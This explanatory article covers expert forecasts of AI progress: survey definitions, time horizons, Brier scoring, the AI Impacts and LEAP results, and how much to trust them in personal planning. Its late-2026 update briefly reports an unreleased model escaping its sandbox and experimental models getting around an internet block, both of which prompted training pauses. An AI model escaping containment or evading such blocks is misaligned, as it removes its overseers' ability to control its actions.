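# Expert Forecasts of AI Progress and How Much Weight to Give Them in Personal Planning

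## What is being forecast and how forecasts are judged

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers give them in surveys, forecasting platforms collect them from many volunteers, modellers derive them from trends in computing power, and the heads of AI companies offer them in interviews and essays. Over the past five years the forecast dates have mostly moved earlier, and people outside the field have started to ask whether they should save, study or plan a family differently as a result. A date alone is not enough to answer that question, because a forecast such as "AGI by 2033" does not specify what AGI is, whether it will exist in one laboratory or be used in every office, or whether the probability is 50% or 95%.

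### Laboratory, economy, household

A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2035 may mean the year a company first has such a system in-house, the year ordinary firms use it, or the year its effects show up in wages and prices. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call these events capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. Computer scientists typically forecast when the capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when the transformation will begin. So an expert who predicts AGI by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

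In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure counts users rather than productivity gains. Opening a chatbot account takes a minute, while factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers before electricity raised productivity. This slower process, usually called diffusion, is what changes national statistics.

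Even when AI changes national statistics, its effects on one person may come much earlier or later. An illustrator may lose commissions years before economists can detect any effect on employment, and a nurse in a slow-moving hospital may notice little until long afterwards. According to Sarma and colleagues, most forecasting methods predict capabilities, and fewer directly predict deployment or transformation. Someone planning a career therefore has to estimate how the forecast change will affect their own work, which depends on their occupation.

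### What the terms mean

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work, but other definitions are in use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" and leaves readers to interpret "most" and "valuable". Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A group led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks created a scale that measures AI against a well-educated adult, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Forecasting platforms use narrower criteria because a referee must be able to apply them, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

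The surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This threshold is very hard to meet, since falling short on a single task is enough to miss it. Other surveys have used nearly the same label for something easier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked one group of researchers about "human-level machine intelligence", for which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

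The AI Impacts surveys also cover full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. An occupation meets this standard once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, leaving aside jobs such as jury service that are meant to be done by a human. The questionnaire in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) adds the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Forecasts of both HLMI and full automation of labour are therefore about when the technology becomes possible, not when it is widely used. The two seem to be nearly the same event, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2023 placed them about 70 years apart.

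Specialists also confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the AI Impacts result for HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's much weaker definition. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although the questionnaire told respondents to ignore deployment. Newspaper reports of forecast dates are likely to confuse the definitions at least as much.

A time horizon is a different sort of quantity, because it measures systems that already exist. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has people with the right expertise carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then sets an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve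 passes through one half. In its standard form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours and, for simplicity, a β of 1. It completes half of the 40-hour tasks. To get 80% success its user must keep to tasks of 10 hours, and for 99% to tasks of about 24 minutes. The hours are human hours throughout: the machine may need far less time, or more.

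The curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for the machine rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon could therefore climb from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on the usual chart. A steadily doubling horizon therefore does not necessarily mean steady gains in ability.

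### Medians, intervals and conditions

Most publicly reported timelines are medians, meaning the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The other half of the probability falls after that year, and some of it may be on the event never happening. A person who wants to be fairly sure that the event will have happened needs the 90% date, which is usually much later because the event can't arrive before today but could arrive at any time after it.

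In the 2016 survey, the average forecast gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. A journalist could therefore correctly report either a 10% chance by 2036 or a median of 2138. Which figure matters depends on the decision. For a worker who hopes to retire in 2040, a 10% chance of losing the last years of salary may deserve some thought, while the median is of almost no use.

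An 80% interval usually runs from the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside a good forecaster's intervals. Reports often print a range that looks the same but shows the spread between different people's answers. If every member of a panel says "2040, give or take thirty years", the spread is narrow even though each member is very uncertain. The reverse also happens. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 panel on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. The median of such a group is close to the view of rather few of its members.

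A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving before 2100 and says that, if it does, the median year is 2045. The chance of AGI by 2045 is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The forecaster's unconditional median is the later year by which the conditional probability reaches two thirds, because 0.75 × 2/3 is 50%. A headline that reports 2045 without the condition therefore makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

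Many forecasts depend on conditions they leave unstated. Those that extend a trend assume that companies will keep spending and training at roughly the present rate, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis largely makes this assumption. A financial crash, a new law or a technical plateau would break it, and an otherwise sound forecast could then be wrong.

### Calibration and the Brier score

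It is often impossible to tell whether a single probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the forecaster may have judged badly, or this may be the one time in five that such an event does not happen. Probabilities can be checked over many forecasts, where a forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen, and likewise for those given 30% or 95%.

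Calibration alone is not enough, since it is compatible with being useless. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. (Some publications add up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

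The table gives the scores for four possible statements and the average score each would earn on events that happen 80% of the time.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The honest answer gets the best average score, whatever the true frequency. If the event happens with frequency q and the forecaster says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the average score. The 50% row is also a useful benchmark, because anyone who averages worse than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions would have done better to say 50% every time.

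Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. AGI will arrive once or not at all, and most current forecasts of when it will arrive will stay unscored for years. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts on nearer questions, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by a particular date, can be scored sooner, but skill at those may or may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

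### Risk and deep uncertainty

A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel, and a life insurer can estimate closely how many of its sixty-year-old customers will die next year. Economists call this risk, meaning that the outcome is unknown but everyone accepts the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, where no such probabilities are available. A more recent term, deep uncertainty, describes situations where people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them.

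The date of AGI fits that description well. Better definitions would remove part of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions. An average can hide this. If all ten members of one panel give AGI a 50% chance by 2040, and another panel has five members who say 10% and five who say 90%, both panels average 50%. But each half of the second panel thinks the other is badly mistaken, and someone who plans for even odds based on that panel's average is using a forecast that none of its members made.

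Some questions about AI are easier to forecast. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, and a forecast of next year's chips is closer to the insurer's problem than to the philosopher's. Forecasting gets harder further into the future, and as the questions move from the technology itself to its effects on people.

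### AI at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, the newest evidence shows AI systems doing much better at some kinds of work than others. METR's update of 20 November found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In mathematics, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would settle one of the field's most famous open problems. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). OpenAI says that its agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four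 hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight (iXBT, 2026, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*). Both shares have at least doubled since March, but they are well below what METR's working-week finding would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, blames the benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Companies have also paused or delayed training. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, after experimental models got around an internet block, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with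 internet blocked*). Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says that no incident prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the industry to slow down but calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

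## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, and most headlines about what "AI researchers" expect are based on it. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. Taken together, these researchers give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098.

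### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so this covers a large part of the academic field. Until 2023 the group invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, in which the survey's leader, Katja Grace, answers its critics.

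Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts ask more questions and compare different wordings of the same one. Respondents are also randomly assigned one of two versions of the questions about dates. The "fixed probabilities" version asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the "fixed years" version asks how likely HLMI is after given periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Consistent people would produce the same forecast either way, but in the first round, respondents given the fixed-years version forecast later dates than those given the fixed-probabilities version.

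Either form yields three pairs of a year and a probability. To get from there to a full forecast, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, normally a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, quickly or slowly depending on the answers. They then average the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

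Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance, according to respondent i's curve, that the event happens by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when F(t) reaches one half.

The group's date is the year in which the average of the researchers' probabilities reaches 50%, which can differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 35% and 25%. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not exist by then. Taking the middle probability instead would put the group at 35% in 2042 and give a later date. The type of curve fitted to each researcher's answers also affects the result. A gamma curve always ends at 100%, so a researcher who suspects that HLMI will never come is counted as expecting it very late. Both the fitting and the averaging require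 a number of judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and a reader who sees only the single year in a newspaper cannot tell how they were made.

### The dates since 2012

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
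| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The one-year difference doesn't affect anything that follows.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly moved, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both then moved much earlier. The HLMI date fell by 13 years between the 2022 survey, which AI Impacts ran from June to August, and the next one in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain part of the drop, but AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change may come from asking different people. The further five-year drop between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same.

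*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013, of 170 people, including attendees of two specialist conferences and some of the field's most cited authors. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Researchers in 2024 gave about the same date for a much harder achievement, because ESPAI sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom did. The earlier group also included people who had travelled to a conference on artificial general intelligence, few of whom would probably have thought the goal hopeless.

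### Two questions, 56 years apart

By the survey's definitions, full automation of labour should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents put it 56 years later. The survey assigns the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from pessimists getting one and optimists the other.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, discusses some possible causes of the gap. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Without that instruction, a researcher who expects a war or a long economic slump would give a later date. The questions on full automation also follow a series about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and respondents have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these jobs may make a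 date as early as 2042 seem less likely. Some respondents may also not accept that an occupation is just a set of tasks. Portfolio reports that after the 2024 round the authors still could not explain why the gap is so large.

The second explanation seems the most plausible, because disruption would have to be both very likely and very long to account for a gap of half a century. If that explanation is right, the later date may be the more considered one, since it comes from people who had just worked through concrete cases. But it may equally be too late, because people who picture one hard-to-automate occupation at a time can easily forget that a general system would improve at all of them together. The survey doesn't show which reading is correct.

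Eight years of AI progress, including the arrival of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, brought the HLMI date forward by 19 years, while changing the question moves the answer by 56 years. A researcher with a worked-out view would not shift that far, so most of the answers are probably first impressions formed while filling in the survey. In the *FAQ*, Grace also sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. She would rather people treat them as rough estimates and as grounds for closer study than act on the exact numbers.

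Under both wordings, the forecast dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for HLMI and 66 for full automation. The early ends of the two forecasts are also fairly close. In the 2023 round, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, but the curves were 69 years apart at the 50% mark. Both questions therefore give a similar answer to a worker who wants to know whether there is some real chance of full automation before a retirement in the 2040s, but neither gives a usable estimate of the most likely decade.

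Respondents also disagree with one another. In the 2016 round, those from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Grace points out that individual forecasts this far apart must, on average, be quite wrong, although the average of them could still be good. Respondents also forecast nearer events, which can be checked sooner. In 2023, they gave AI at least even odds of building a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028, and of writing a song by then that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one.

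### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most quoted number from the 2024 round comes from AI Impacts' question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.2% across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered. Portfolio adds that 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median was 10%, which the Czech site Smartmania also reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

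The median rose to 10% in 2024 from its usual 5% in earlier rounds, but researchers probably didn't become twice as worried in a year. People who answer such questions tend to pick round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in the middle change their minds. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51%. It had risen somewhat, or perhaps stayed at the top of its earlier range, and a share just over half is enough to bring the median to 10%.

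People also change what the figure means when they repeat it. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. His description leaves out permanent disempowerment, which the question also covered and which could mean that people survive but no longer control anything. Grace says one of the survey's real weaknesses is that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between death and loss of control, though judging by some of their comments, the share for literal extinction may be low. Two of the three versions of the question also set no time limit, so the answer cannot be turned into a risk for the next ten or twenty years.

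Some critics doubt that people who write "5%" mean it. A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues showed participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the effect has been found only once. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. Her point about entering 0% or 1% is a good reply to the worry about careless rounding, but a weaker one to the possibility that people have no settled number and are influenced by the format of the question, as they seem to be when asked about dates.

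The probability people give for a risk can also differ from how much they worry about it. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when free to name any concern. In ESPAI, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping to spread false information, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers don't contradict the researchers' probability estimates. Most homeowners worry far less from day to day about house fires than about the mortgage, but still insure against fires.

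### Who answered, and when

About nine in ten of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer. This hardly matters if their views match the respondents', but any difference would shift the overall average by almost as much, because there are about nine nonrespondents for each respondent. For example, if respondents gave an average 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and nonrespondents would have given 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41%.

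Some researchers decline to take part on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to join the 2023 round because of how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But people who work on AI safety are often keen to respond, and Grace admits that they are probably over-represented.

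She argues that a low response rate is normal for a mailing of this size, since an analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10% for a list of 20,000 names. She also notes that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have been safety specialists. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

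That last check is convincing evidence that activists did not produce the 5% answer to the risk question, but it doesn't show that the 2042 date would survive if everyone replied. The *FAQ* offers less evidence about dates. The most relevant finding is that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and as a group they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the date a little earlier. Sarma and colleagues worry about a bias that would make the reported date too early, because people who believe in the field's potential may be more likely to work in it and to answer the survey.

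Portfolio reports that the survey team considers staff at the leading AI companies under-represented in ESPAI, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. The team does not correct for this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. Including more company staff in ESPAI would therefore probably produce earlier dates, but it is harder to say whether those dates would be more accurate. Company staff have seen unreleased models that the academics have not, but they also work for, and often own shares in, firms that profit when others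 expect rapid progress. In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, Barfield (2025) found that many outside researchers regard the firms' claims as marketing.

The answers are also old. They were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them and are two years old as of December 2026, so the respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 and 2026. Grace posted the 2023 findings more than a year before a journal printed them because, she wrote, survey results are much more interesting sooner than later, yet the 2024 findings took longer to appear. Since each of the last two rounds brought the HLMI date forward, a reader may expect the next one to do so again. A reader who is confident of that should already be using a date earlier than 2042 rather than waiting for the survey to confirm it. How much earlier is a guess, because the last two shifts were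 13 years and five years.

### Whether scaling is enough

ESPAI asks when advanced AI will arrive, but not how. In 2025, the AAAI published a survey of 475 people that addressed how, alongside a report by 24 experienced researchers led by its president, Francesca Rossi. According to The Decoder, 67% of the sample were academics and 53% were North American. TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

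Three quarters of the respondents did not believe that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. This figure is compatible with an early date for AGI, though sceptics often cite it as if it were a late one. A researcher may believe that AGI needs a new idea and also that someone will have the idea in 2028, since thousands of well-paid people are looking for it. Respondents who gave the same answer may also have had different "current approaches" in mind, because companies change their training methods every year. The result does count against one argument for early dates, which extends the growth in computing power and assumes that intelligence will follow.

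In a newer poll, some researchers held both beliefs. The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI was here or would be by 2031, while 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views.

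This is probably the survey that Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The Cybernews figures in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* match, with nearly 40% for slowing down and 15.7% for a temporary halt. ESPAI's respondents were more evenly divided in 2024. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one.

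Cybernews's 2031 cannot replace ESPAI's 2042 because the definitions differ, and matching a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks is far easier than beating everyone at all of them. The numbers are also weak evidence of a two-year swing in opinion, because 103 people is a small sample. Even if the sample were random, a result near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. It was not random, since these researchers chose to answer an online poll about AI risk a month after the heads of the largest companies had called for a slower pace.

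## Panels that answer the same questions repeatedly

ESPAI's dates can change between rounds because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. A panel separates these two causes by surveying the same people each time. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, has run the first continuous panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

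### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts of the kind that policymakers tend to consult. They drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, using citation counts, conference papers, work on leading models and the staff pages of institutions. Of the 4,013 people on the lists, 280 (about 7%) had completed at least one survey, though the team may not have invited everyone listed. The other experts came from sources such as TIME magazine's lists of influential people in AI and recommendations from people already invited.

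The institute also asks its questions of members of the American public and superforecasters, people with outstanding accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by American intelligence. They don't need special knowledge of AI, which makes them a useful check on experts who may be too close to the subject.

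Panelists receive a new set of questions, called a wave, every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Part of their pay depends on accuracy, measured by scoring rules like the Brier score. This encourages honest answers about next year but has little effect on answers about 2050, which nobody can score until long after the panel has ended.

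Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the respondents resemble the people on the original lists, and report that this leaves their main conclusions unchanged. Weighting can correct for visible differences such as field, but not for any greater enthusiasm about AI among those who chose to join. The panel also gives some evidence on whether ESPAI would produce earlier dates if it included more company staff. In the first three waves, forecasts differed little between industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, and the disagreement was among individuals within each group.

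### How views moved in nine months

In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist assigned a probability to each level, which gave an average level for that person. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The averages below come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

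| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts moved up by a fifth of a level, and the superforecasters closed about half the gap between the two groups. The share of experts who gave the highest probability to a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest given how much the models improved over those nine months.

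Individual panelists' answers changed more than the averages did. About 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, while the other 74% stayed within a level of their first answer. One level is the distance from credit cards to electricity, so even those 74% could have changed their minds considerably. Some of this movement is probably noise, because people rarely give the same numbers when they answer a hard question twice. This noise mostly cancels out in an average, so the small upward shift in the average is more believable than any one person's change.

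The comparison has two weaknesses. The 264 panelists are only about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters the institute first recruited, and people who keep answering may follow AI more closely than those who stop. Panelists can also see the group's results between waves, so superforecasters may have raised their forecasts because of what AI systems did or because they read that the experts' forecasts were higher.

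### The date for AGI

In Wave 8 the institute also asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

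The median expert put the chance of this at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the overall chances are only 0.8 times as large.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
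| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the experts' conditional median. (The multiplication is approximate, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year may be different people.)

LEAP requires a less capable system than ESPAI does, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, yet its forecast date is later than ESPAI's 2042. LEAP also requires that a product be on sale and that a majority of the panel accept it as AGI, which might add a few years. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answered and how each team asked its questions and combined the answers.

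Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the first three waves. In Wave 8 they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and a nearer milestone, an AI model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Their median date for the nearer milestone was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts may be too cautious about such milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that their median forecast for the top 2026 score on a hard coding test was 14%, and that a model reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

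### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

For many LEAP questions, panelists have to assume that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same scenarios. Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, but not how widely people will use it.

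In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But it had asked experts what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

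A share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will be elected. Suppose, in a version of titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

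so she should answer 36%. Working backwards with the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The assumptions are invented, but they show how far apart the two numbers can be.

Nobody knows how many panelists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted he had misread it. The answers behind the 23% are probably a mix of vote shares and probabilities, and no later analysis can separate them.

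The institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but copies with the old wording still circulate. Its researchers defended the question itself because they can check the result of a vote in 2030 and pay people for accuracy, whereas experts may never agree on which scenario came true. They also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. Titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for a plain probability as well as an answer that can be scored. That would have taken the panelists a minute or two and avoided the problem.

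The correction does not address Bouchard's other objection. The slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while forecasters on the platform Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panelists choose the closest match, so "slow" also covers every future in which AI achieves less than that scenario describes. A 28% share for "slow" therefore doesn't mean a 28% chance that AI will do everything in the scenario.

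Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, but still about which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. On average, their economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The figure for rapid progress is well below LEAP's 23%, as titotal's reasoning would predict, but the comparison is only suggestive because different people answered the two surveys.

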